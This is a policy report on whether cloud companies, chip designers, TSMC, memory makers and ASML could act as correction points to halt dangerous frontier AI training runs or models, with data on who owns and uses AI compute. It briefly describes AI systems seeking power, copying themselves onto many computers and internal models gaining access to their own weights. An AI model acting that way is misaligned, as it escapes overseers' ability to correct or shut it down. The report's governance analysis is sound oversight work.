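# Cloud providers and chip suppliers as correction points for frontier AI developers

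## The question and the supply chain behind frontier AI

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Training one of these models takes many thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre for weeks. Some developers rent this computing capacity, or "compute", from cloud companies, and others buy chips for their own data centres. Some steps in manufacturing the chips rely on one firm to do work that almost no other firm can do.

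Policy researchers are interested in this dependence because it might offer a way to intervene if an AI project turned dangerous. If a government failed to persuade or compel the developer, an essential supplier could withhold what the developer needs. If there are fewer such suppliers than developers, fewer people would have to agree to act.

### Why the number of actors matters

Some arguments for catastrophic risk from AI include a premise that society fails to correct dangerous systems in time. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split one such argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it and all with a horizon of 2070:

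1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand the value of power and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
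5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The percentages are Carlsmith's own rough credences. They multiply to about 5%, but by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Failure to correct enters the estimate mainly through the fifth premise. Carlsmith uses "correction" for cases where people notice an AI system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from getting that power. Correction is easy when a laboratory sees its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down, and hard when the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. The fourth premise also reflects some of this failure, because damage on the scale it describes would probably mean that people had already responded badly to smaller incidents. The estimate is the product of the premises'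 probabilities, so better means of correction that cut the fifth from 40% to 20% would halve the total.

Philosophers dispute the argument at several points. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would be useful to agents with many different goals, but finds no good argument that such agents would pursue it as far as disempowering humanity. Correction would matter even if Thorstad is right, because a model that helps someone design a pathogen is dangerous whether or not it seeks power.

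Once a few actors can build such systems, Carlsmith expects more to follow, and a larger group will have a wider range of beliefs and motives. Some developers will be overconfident about their own safety work, some will accept more risk for profit, and some will operate beyond the reach of the courts and regulators that restrain the others. One careless developer may be enough for a failure. Careless developers may also move faster because they can put more of their effort into capability, which puts pressure on cautious developers to keep up. After a serious incident, Carlsmith would expect product recalls, new laws, and perhaps international agreements. Climate change is a sobering comparison. A scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem kept growing, partly because so many actors contributed to it.

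As Carlsmith says, how much weight this deserves is an empirical question. Drug companies race each other to market without an obvious collapse in safety, possibly because liability and regulation enforce a minimum standard. Countries have also held back from human cloning, and nuclear weapons have spread less than Carlsmith would have predicted in 1950. If every AI developer uses similar methods, their systems may turn out safe or unsafe together, and the number of developers matters less.

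Suppliers' leverage is relevant to only part of this problem. It may reduce the number of actors who must agree on a response, but it does not reduce the number of developers who might build something dangerous.

### Three levels of correction

From here on, this report uses "correction" somewhat more broadly than Carlsmith does, to mean making a developer fix, pause or withdraw an AI system or training run that others judge dangerous. A correction point is a firm or government whose decision can bring about a correction. Corrections come at different levels, and a supplier with a lot of power at one level may have none at another.

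Withdrawing a released model is the most immediate correction. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes how regulators could trace harmful outputs to a particular model, then work with the company that hosts it to shut it down, much as authorities deal with an anonymous website selling illegal drugs by going to whoever runs the servers. This works as long as the model runs only on machines the host controls. Once a developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a thief has stolen them, nobody can count on finding every computer that runs it, because running a single copy takes far less compute than training the model did.

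Halting a training run is easier in one respect. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide, and the owner of the hardware can lock a user out, which the owner of an algorithm cannot do. Sastry and colleagues think that some control over development is necessary because rules about deployment would miss stolen copies. They also worry about models used only inside a company, which might gain access to private code or even their own weights. But halting a run leaves every earlier model in service. A data-centre owner who wanted to stop both training and deployment could cut off the customer altogether, since developers use compute for both. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates in its dataset *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute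 for research and training and about half for serving users.

Suppliers can also slow a developer's future growth by no longer delivering chips or the machines that make them. The developer keeps the chips it already has. The effect is delayed partly because the factory makes the processor itself about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, according to Epoch AI. Chips also stay useful for years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports an analysis in which the median time between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

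However, a halt in deliveries would soon matter because so much of the world's AI compute is new. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If additions continued at that pace, the total stock would also double every nine months, and after a year without deliveries buyers would have 2^(−12/9), or about 40%, of the compute they would otherwise have had.

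### From a model back to the machines

When OpenAI trains a model on Nvidia chips, it contributes the researchers, data and training methods. It also decides when to start a run and what to release, but it owns very little of the hardware.

The hardware belongs to data-centre owners. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic. They supply buildings with electricity, cooling, a fast network and the chips already installed. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, a label for the largest data-centre owners that also covers Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale are neoclouds, newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

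Nvidia designs the chips, known as GPUs, but does not manufacture them. It also writes the software that programmers use to work with them. AMD competes with it directly, while Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium. Nvidia often does not sell to the developer directly. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, NVIDIA (2026) describes AI model makers as using its systems at cloud providers, and lists server manufacturers and distributors among its direct customers. Its most obvious leverage is therefore over who receives new chips, and it has less control over how tenants in someone else's data centre use the chips it has already supplied.

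Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips for other firms), which builds the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. Google, Amazon and AMD also use TSMC, so a developer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on the same foundry. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a TSMC process called 4NP, Google's TPUv6 and Amazon's Trainium2 use 5-nanometre processes, and AMD's MI350 and Google's TPUv7 use 3-nanometre ones (the figures are names for manufacturing generations and no longer measure anything on the chip). According to Epoch AI, TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres.

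The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside it in stacks and is fast enough to keep it supplied with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit in enough short connections. This specialised process is called CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. TSMC controls essentially all of this capacity too, although Nvidia has begun to arrange advanced packaging in the United States with Amkor and SPIL.

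Packaging was the worst shortage in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory then took its place, and Epoch AI expects it to remain scarce through 2027. Suppliers probably lose less by refusing a customer during a shortage, since another buyer is waiting to take that customer's share.

Both TSMC and the memory makers print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes growing use of EUV among makers of advanced processors and of DRAM, the type of memory used in high-bandwidth stacks, so the memory makers depend on ASML too. ASML itself has about 5,100 suppliers.

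ASML does not deal directly with AI developers, though. It sells to chip factories that serve many industries. The four leading American designers of AI chips took only about 11% of leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, with phones, PCs and networking equipment among the other uses. If ASML withheld machines, it could not single out one AI company, because the decision would affect a chipmaker and, over time, all of that chipmaker's customers.

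China has a partly separate supply chain. After American export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, Huawei had its Ascend chips made elsewhere. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

### The developers to count against

Whether focusing on suppliers means dealing with fewer companies depends on how many frontier developers there are. Epoch AI tracks five that, by its estimates, represented the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, and now part of SpaceX). Including Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba makes the list longer. A looser definition of the frontier makes it much longer, and Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 of "tens of organizations". A count of five makes a reduction harder to show, since there are fewer developers to start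 from.

These companies start to depend on outside suppliers at different points in the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside suppliers for data centres. Meta and SpaceX have their own data centres but use Nvidia's chips. Google has its own data centres and chip design, so the first suppliers it cannot replace with its own operations are the foundry and the memory makers. Some of these companies are also suppliers themselves. Google rents compute to competing developers, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A company that supplies its competitors might have reasons other than safety for cutting off a customer, or for declining to.

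Epoch AI names five cloud companies that rent to OpenAI and Anthropic, so there are at least as many cloud providers as developers. High-bandwidth memory has three makers, and leading-edge manufacturing and EUV lithography have about one supplier each. Some of these companies could stop a particular model tomorrow, while others could only slow the whole industry some years from now. The question to test at each layer is whether the suppliers who must act to correct a developer are fewer than the developers, and whether they will remain fewer as developers design their own chips and governments build their own data centres.

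## Theory: when suppliers reduce the number of actors who must act

The case for intervening through suppliers depends on computing hardware being physical. Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute easier to regulate than the data, algorithms and talent that go into an AI model. Compute is detectable, because a large cluster is hard to hide, and excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one runs, and its supply chain is concentrated in a few companies.

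Excludability matters most for corrections. Anyone who downloads a published algorithm can pass on perfect copies at almost no cost, and the publisher cannot take them back. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Nobody can copy a chip this way, and only one customer can use it at a time. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, but a finished model low on detectability and quantifiability and only medium on excludability. These ratings are their own judgements, but they help explain why someone worried about a model might go to the owner of the hardware.

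Detectability, excludability and quantifiability describe what one hardware owner can do to one customer. Only concentration affects how many owners must agree, and less directly than it may seem.

### What clouds could do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that these properties would allow cloud companies to play. As securers, they protect model weights and other secrets from theft. As record keepers, they hold data on who used how much compute. As verifiers, they check who a customer is and whether its activity matches what it has reported, for example whether a developer who claims to be training several small models is really training one large one. As enforcers, they restrict or end a customer's access. Similarly, airlines already verify passengers' identities and deny boarding when the rules require it, and banks keep records and block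 illicit payments.

Some of these roles are much easier than others. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that cutting off a customer's account was highly feasible, and clouds were already doing it routinely. Cutting off one particular model was not possible unless the cloud looked at the customer's code or data. A cloud can also take milder steps, such as switching off one workload or reducing a customer's compute while regulators investigate. It can write safety conditions into its terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government.

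*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) makes the most developed proposal of this kind, a know-your-customer scheme adapted from banking. The government would set a threshold for the total number of operations a customer's chips perform. The paper suggests starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models would have reached at the time. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate the number of operations from the bill without looking at the customer's data.

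Before a customer crossed the threshold, the cloud provider would have to identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls it or owns at least 25%. The provider would check these details against official registries, ask what the compute was for, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The government could then require the provider to refuse them. Egan and Heim see this flexibility as an advantage over export controls. A government cannot recall a chip after export or control how its new owner uses it, while a cloud provider can shut off access at any time.

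In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that might help with cyberattacks. A year later, the Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) urges Congress to have the department finalize the identity checks and drop the reports on model training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes making customer checks part of a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI development, in which cloud providers would refuse large amounts of compute to any user without approval.

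Heim and colleagues argue that working through cloud providers simplifies regulation because each typically serves several AI companies. That may well save a regulator some work, but it does not imply that fewer companies have to act to stop a dangerous project.

### From few suppliers to few correction points

Suppose lab A rents from clouds 1 and 2, lab B rents from clouds 2 and 3, and lab C owns its data centre. Stopping all three labs through the owners of their hardware would require four companies to act: the three clouds and lab C itself. Asking the labs directly would require only three agreements.

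A cut set is a group of suppliers whose joint refusal would deprive a developer of what it needs. In the example, lab A's cut set is {1, 2}, lab B's is {2, 3} and lab C's is {C}. Stopping everyone takes every company that appears in any of these sets:

|{1, 2} ∪ {2, 3} ∪ {C}| = 4

Cloud 2 serves two labs but counts once, which lowers the total by one actor. The extra clouds that labs A and B use raise it by more than that. Small changes to the example can raise or lower the total.

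| Arrangement | Who must refuse | Number |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Clouds 1, 2 and 3, lab C | 4 |
| Lab A gives up cloud 1 | Clouds 2 and 3, lab C | 3 |
| Labs A and B both rent only from cloud 2 | Cloud 2, lab C | 2 |
| As above at the start, but a fourth cloud has room for lab A or B | Clouds 1, 2, 3 and 4, lab C | 5 |
| One foundry makes everyone's chips | The foundry | 1, for new chips only |

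The cut set includes the fourth cloud, even though nobody rents from it yet, because it must include every supplier who could step in soon enough to make the others' refusal pointless. The foundry can act alone because the clouds and lab C all depend on it and cannot get chips elsewhere, but existing chips would keep running if it refused. The number of actors who must act falls only where developers share a supplier they cannot replace.

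The number of companies that must act also depends on the kind of correction. Suppose labs A and B each get half their compute from cloud 2, and each needs 80% of its total for a large training run. Cloud 2 could then halt both runs by itself, at least until the labs found more capacity or settled for smaller runs. Two companies could halt training at all three labs, including lab C, but taking the labs' released models offline would still require all four companies.

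If only one developer is dangerous, suppliers cannot reduce the number of actors who must act, because it is already one. They can still provide a second way to stop the developer if it refuses. Suppose lab B would agree to stop with a probability of one half, and clouds 2 and 3 would each agree to cut it off with the same probability. If these decisions were independent, both clouds would agree a quarter of the time. The chance that the lab or both clouds agreed would be 1 − (1/2 × 3/4), or 62.5%, compared with 50% for asking the lab alone.

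Under the same assumptions, all three labs would agree to stop 12.5% of the time and all four hardware owners about 6% of the time, while the single foundry would agree half the time. It is unrealistic to assume that these companies would decide independently, since they would read the same news and might answer to the same government. Still, the figures show how quickly the odds of agreement fall as more companies have to agree. Relying on one foundry is also risky, because there is no other foundry to ask if it declines.

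### Four further conditions

To serve as a correction point, even a supplier that several developers share and cannot replace must see the problem, be willing and able to act in time, and have no rival ready to take over the business.

Cloud providers can see quite a lot about how customers use their hardware but very little about whether a model is dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that each provider's data cover only its own customers, so they miss developers' own data centres and do not show what one customer is doing across several clouds. If a lab split a training run between two providers, neither might notice anything unusual. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers having providers watch for unusually heavy use of a finished model, which might reveal someone searching for software vulnerabilities, but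 it is uncertain whether such use would stand out from ordinary business. Foundries can see even less, since they know how many wafers they processed but nothing about what anyone trains on the finished chips.

Heim and colleagues note that a cloud provider could act on information from law enforcement instead of its own monitoring. This is probably the more realistic way for a supplier to learn that a model is dangerous, but it increases the number of actors who must act, because somebody else has to discover the danger and convince the supplier.

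The law has long had to deal with people who could prevent misconduct but may be unwilling to. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines when the law should hold people, such as an accountant whose client commits fraud, liable for misconduct that they might have prevented but neither committed nor mainly profited from. Banks' early experience suggests that a legal duty achieves little unless regulators enforce it. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp increase in reports. A cloud provider that cuts off a frontier developer loses one of its largest customers, so I would not expect many providers to do it voluntarily over a disputed safety concern.

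A cloud provider can cut off a developer faster than a foundry can, because a foundry's refusal takes months to affect the developer. But that speed is useful only if someone decides quickly to cut off access, and a developer with a large contract will want to argue its case first.

Rivals can undo a supplier's refusal completely. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a customer whom one cloud turns away can spread its work over other clouds or other countries. Some bank customers did something similar, known as "structuring", when banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day. They split their money between accounts or days to stay below the limit. Egan and Heim suggest that clouds share information to catch developers who do the same with compute, although American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Heim and colleagues think that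 many countries would have to adopt any such scheme for it to work, since AI work could otherwise move to wherever the rules are weakest. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, concludes that oversight through intermediaries such as clouds is necessary but insufficient, partly because people can run capable models with published weights without going through a few large clouds.

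### When one government commands several suppliers

A government can remove some of these difficulties by giving every supplier the same order. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, explain how states gain this kind of power. International networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their case studies are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea more generally as using one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it.

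Know-your-customer records would give a government something like the panopticon effect over AI developers, and an order to stop serving a customer would be a chokepoint. If one government has authority over clouds 1, 2 and 3 and over lab C, only one actor in the example has to decide, instead of four. Whether each company is willing to act then matters much less, and none of them can take the customers that another has refused.

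However, a government in that position could often order the developers directly. If labs A and B are in the same country as lab C, the government can stop all three without involving a cloud. Going through suppliers helps when a developer disobeys, hides what it is doing, or is abroad. If lab B is a foreign company renting from clouds 2 and 3, the government may have no authority over the lab but can still order the clouds to stop serving it.

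Some proposals would use this leverage to set conditions in advance. Egan and Heim cite Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who wanted the United States to sell its most advanced chips only to buyers that accept minimum AI standards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a system of oversight. Under an ordinary contract, the supplier keeps providing compute until someone decides to stop it. If each new delivery needs approval, the developer has to keep showing that it complies, and deliveries stop if nobody acts.

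Farrell and Newman say that a state can use this power only if it has effective jurisdiction over the hubs and suitable institutions and norms at home. Jurisdiction over AI's supply chain is incomplete, because the leading foundry is Taiwanese and the only maker of EUV machines is Dutch. A government elsewhere may need the cooperation of those two governments, which increases the number of actors who must act. Domestic institutions can also be weak. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, as short of money and dependent on outdated computer systems. Farrell and Newman also warn against overusing the power, because states that have been targeted, or expect to be, look for ways around the hub.

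### Suppliers with a stake in the outcome

Ramzanali points out that the parent companies of the three largest clouds are suppliers, investors, customers and competitors of AI companies all at once, whereas the suppliers in the example so far have had no interest in the labs beyond the rent. By 2025 Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. A supplier that cuts off a lab it has invested in loses money on its stake as well as the rent. A supplier that competes with a lab has the opposite incentive, and could use a safety concern as a pretext for holding it back. There is some evidence that clouds favour their partners. The US Federal Trade Commission found that one large cloud had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve a major AI partner.

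Ramzanali's proposals include separating cloud businesses from the rest of their companies, requiring clouds to treat similar customers alike, and requiring them to publish their policies on denying service. These rules should make refusals more credible because they would look less like attacks on a competitor. However, the equal-treatment rule would protect "lawful and reasonable use", so a developer could invoke it against a cloud that cut it off over a danger no law yet covers. The rule would therefore need an explicit safety exception.

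Ramzanali also proposes laws that make it easier for customers to switch clouds, which would weaken suppliers' leverage more directly. Customers find it hard to leave a cloud because they have to rewrite software, retrain staff and often pay fees to move their data. Reducing these barriers would be good for competition, but it would also make it easier for a developer to replace a cloud that has refused it. I doubt that policymakers can have both a fully competitive cloud market and clouds that act as strong correction points, unless the law binds all of them.

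### Monitoring and privacy

Cloud providers can verify what customers are doing only by collecting information about them, and the US Constitution limits how much of this the government can require. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines two of these limits. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches. It does not normally apply to private companies, but it may apply to a cloud provider that searches customers' data mainly to help the government. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak, and courts have treated some computer code as speech.

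Lu thinks that a duty to report how much compute a customer uses would probably survive in court, because the information is factual and cloud providers already collect it. A duty to judge whether a model could be useful to criminals is less likely to survive, because the judgement is partly subjective. Forcing providers to build a way around their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. The largest providers offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while the chips are processing it, so the provider cannot read it. A general order to undo this would affect far more customers than the few who might be training something dangerous.

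Lu proposes limiting reports to narrow, objective measures, but these are less useful. Chip-hours, for example, are easy to count but are a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous. In response to privacy concerns, Heim and colleagues point out that frontier AI involves a small number of corporate customers, and that laws such as Europe's GDPR protect individuals much more than companies. This helps with identity checks and usage records but does not solve the problem of judging a model that the cloud provider cannot see.

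I think the privacy objection is strong when cloud providers inspect what their customers are doing, but weaker when they only enforce. If an independent evaluator or a government agency has shown that a model is dangerous, the provider can close the developer's account without reading any of its data.

### The case against using compute at home

Ball argues that compute is the wrong basis for governing AI within the United States, while accepting that frontier AI is impossible without frontier compute and that policymakers can track hardware much more easily than software. Compute policy has mostly aimed to deny chips to adversaries, and denying them to one's own economy would make no sense. Having chips monitor what they compute instead would, at the very least, build a security hole into all frontier hardware. Ball's example is the Chinese infiltration of American phone networks, which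 exploited systems that the law had required for police wiretaps. Monitoring might also drive AI work underground, to consumer hardware or networks of scattered computers, and encourage other countries to build their own supply chains.

Most of these objections concern surveillance built into chips or broad limits on supply, and a cloud provider can close one account without either. As for the underground market, Ball wrote in 2025 that scattered networks could train "modestly sophisticated" models, so frontier developers still depend on large clusters. Sastry and colleagues would in any case leave small-scale computing alone.

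The argument about incentives is harder to answer. A developer that expects its suppliers to act against it has a reason to find others or build its own data centre, so suppliers may lose their leverage by using it. Ball also estimates that more efficient algorithms cut the cost of a new capability by about 90% within a year. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, concede that such progress weakens controls on compute, but argue that as long as more compute keeps producing better models, a few companies will reach the highest capabilities first. If so, suppliers can help delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but they cannot prevent it indefinitely.

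Ball instead proposes that government-supervised private bodies certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would give developers a reason to behave well and might prevent some dangerous projects from starting. But a developer that didn't volunteer could keep training, so someone would still need a way to stop it.

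### Capture and abuse

A company or agency that can stop a dangerous project can also stop a harmless one. In the same article, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield warn that companies could capture the regulators who control compute, and that officials could use the power corruptly or to strengthen authoritarian rule. Private enforcers pose a similar risk. In *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of companies that police other companies for regulators, Van Loo finds the arrangement promising for agencies with few resources, but warns that it creates a large area of "unaccountable authority" if badly designed.

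Sharing the power is one possible safeguard. Sastry and colleagues discuss control systems in which several parties would have to approve a risky training run, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield compare these to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open. In an example with invented numbers, five parties each have a 60% chance of voting to block a dangerous run and a 10% chance of voting to block a safe one for selfish reasons. If they decide independently and any one of them can block a run, they stop the dangerous run 99% of the time, but they also stop the safe one 41% of the time. If three must agree, those figures fall to 68% and about 1%. Lowering the number of actors who must act therefore makes both correction and abuse easier.

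Heim, Anderljung and Belfield also recommend legal limits on what regulators can demand and from whom, protection for whistleblowers, public reports and court review. Court review may be too slow to stop a dangerous training run. A temporary suspension could help, because the cloud provider would pause the workload and keep the customer's data intact while a court or regulator decides. If the concern turned out to be mistaken, the developer would lose some days of work but not the model.

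## Ownership data: who owns and who uses AI computing power

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use, which makes the large cloud companies possible correction points. But the same data show that compute has about as many important owners as there are frontier developers, and possibly more.

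### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It converts them into H100-equivalents so that different chips can be added together. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 chip doing 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is rated about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

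Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The table shows how many each owner has, based on Epoch AI's estimates. For Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, it uses the rounded versions of those estimates in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026).

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
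| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| SpaceX | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, together | just over 1 | 5% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 | 17% |

Nobody publishes a list of who bought which chips, so Epoch AI works mostly from financial reports. Nvidia tells investors roughly what fraction of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers), usually about half, and financial analysts estimate how much each of them buys. These estimates put Microsoft at about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 and Meta at about 13%. Hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than other customers. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at one half, they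 get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than average.

The CoreWeave figure is firmer because the company publishes its power capacity and, until 2024, published its chip count. Epoch AI could also check the figure against revenue. At ordinary rental prices, the estimated fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

The hyperscalers' total is less certain. Epoch AI first estimated their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%, then revised it to 71%. The estimate may well change by a few percentage points again. As of late November 2026, Epoch had released newer data on chip sales, but its ownership total still ran only through the end of 2025.

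The Chinese figure leaves out chips smuggled past American export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Including the upper estimate would more than double China's share in the table. The data also omit the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Epoch AI thinks these companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do. "Everyone else" includes dozens of neoclouds, national computing projects and companies such as Tesla, and no one has a full breakdown of them.

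Rated speed is an imperfect measure too. It works best for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. When chips run models for users, memory and connections between chips often matter more. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Two owners with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore be able to serve quite different numbers of users.

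### Who uses them

Epoch AI separately estimates how much compute each of the five leading American developers had available for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025, because ownership figures alone would make OpenAI and Anthropic look like minor players.

| Developer | Median (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
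| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

The estimate for OpenAI is among the best supported, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the method. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that these figures cover only computing equipment. If they also include cooling and other overheads, the equipment itself drew less. Adjusting for this possibility and for rounding gives a median estimate of 1.95 gigawatts for 2025.

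Epoch AI next estimates which chips used that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about one quarter earlier. The mix matters because newer chips do more with the same electricity. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's mixed fleet provides roughly 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.74 million in total. Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain steps to produce the range in the table.

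Epoch AI then made a second estimate based on spending instead of electricity. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI used these totals to estimate the rate of spending at the end of 2025 and divided that rate by the going rental prices. The result was 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% below the first estimate. The two methods agree less well for 2024, for which spending gives an estimate of 506,000 and electricity gives 384,000.

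Estimates for the other developers involve more guesswork. Anthropic's comes largely from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look small. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% as large. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's.

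For Google DeepMind, the problem is how Google divides its fleet. Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owns and estimates that 69% of them were installed and running. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which also serves Google DeepMind's models to companies. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

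5.0 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million

Much of the wide range comes from the last two percentages, which nobody outside Google can check. Meta's split is similarly hard to estimate because the systems that choose advertisements and posts for its users also run on AI chips. Epoch AI assigns about half of Meta's working fleet to the company's frontier lab, but anything from a third to four-fifths seems possible.

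### Are there fewer owners than developers?

A simple count gives five hyperscalers and five developers, but it treats SpaceXAI as equal to OpenAI, which has almost three times as much compute. The effective number adjusts for size. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Five companies of equal size have an effective number of 5. If one company instead has 80% of the market and the other four have 5% each, the effective number is about 1.5.

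The five developers' medians add up to 6.13 million H100-equivalents, which gives them shares of about 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%:

*N* = 1 / (0.081 + 0.067 + 0.038 + 0.026 + 0.010) ≈ 4.5

The uncertainty in the estimates makes little difference to the effective number, which would still be 4.1 if Google DeepMind were at the top of its range and the others at their medians.

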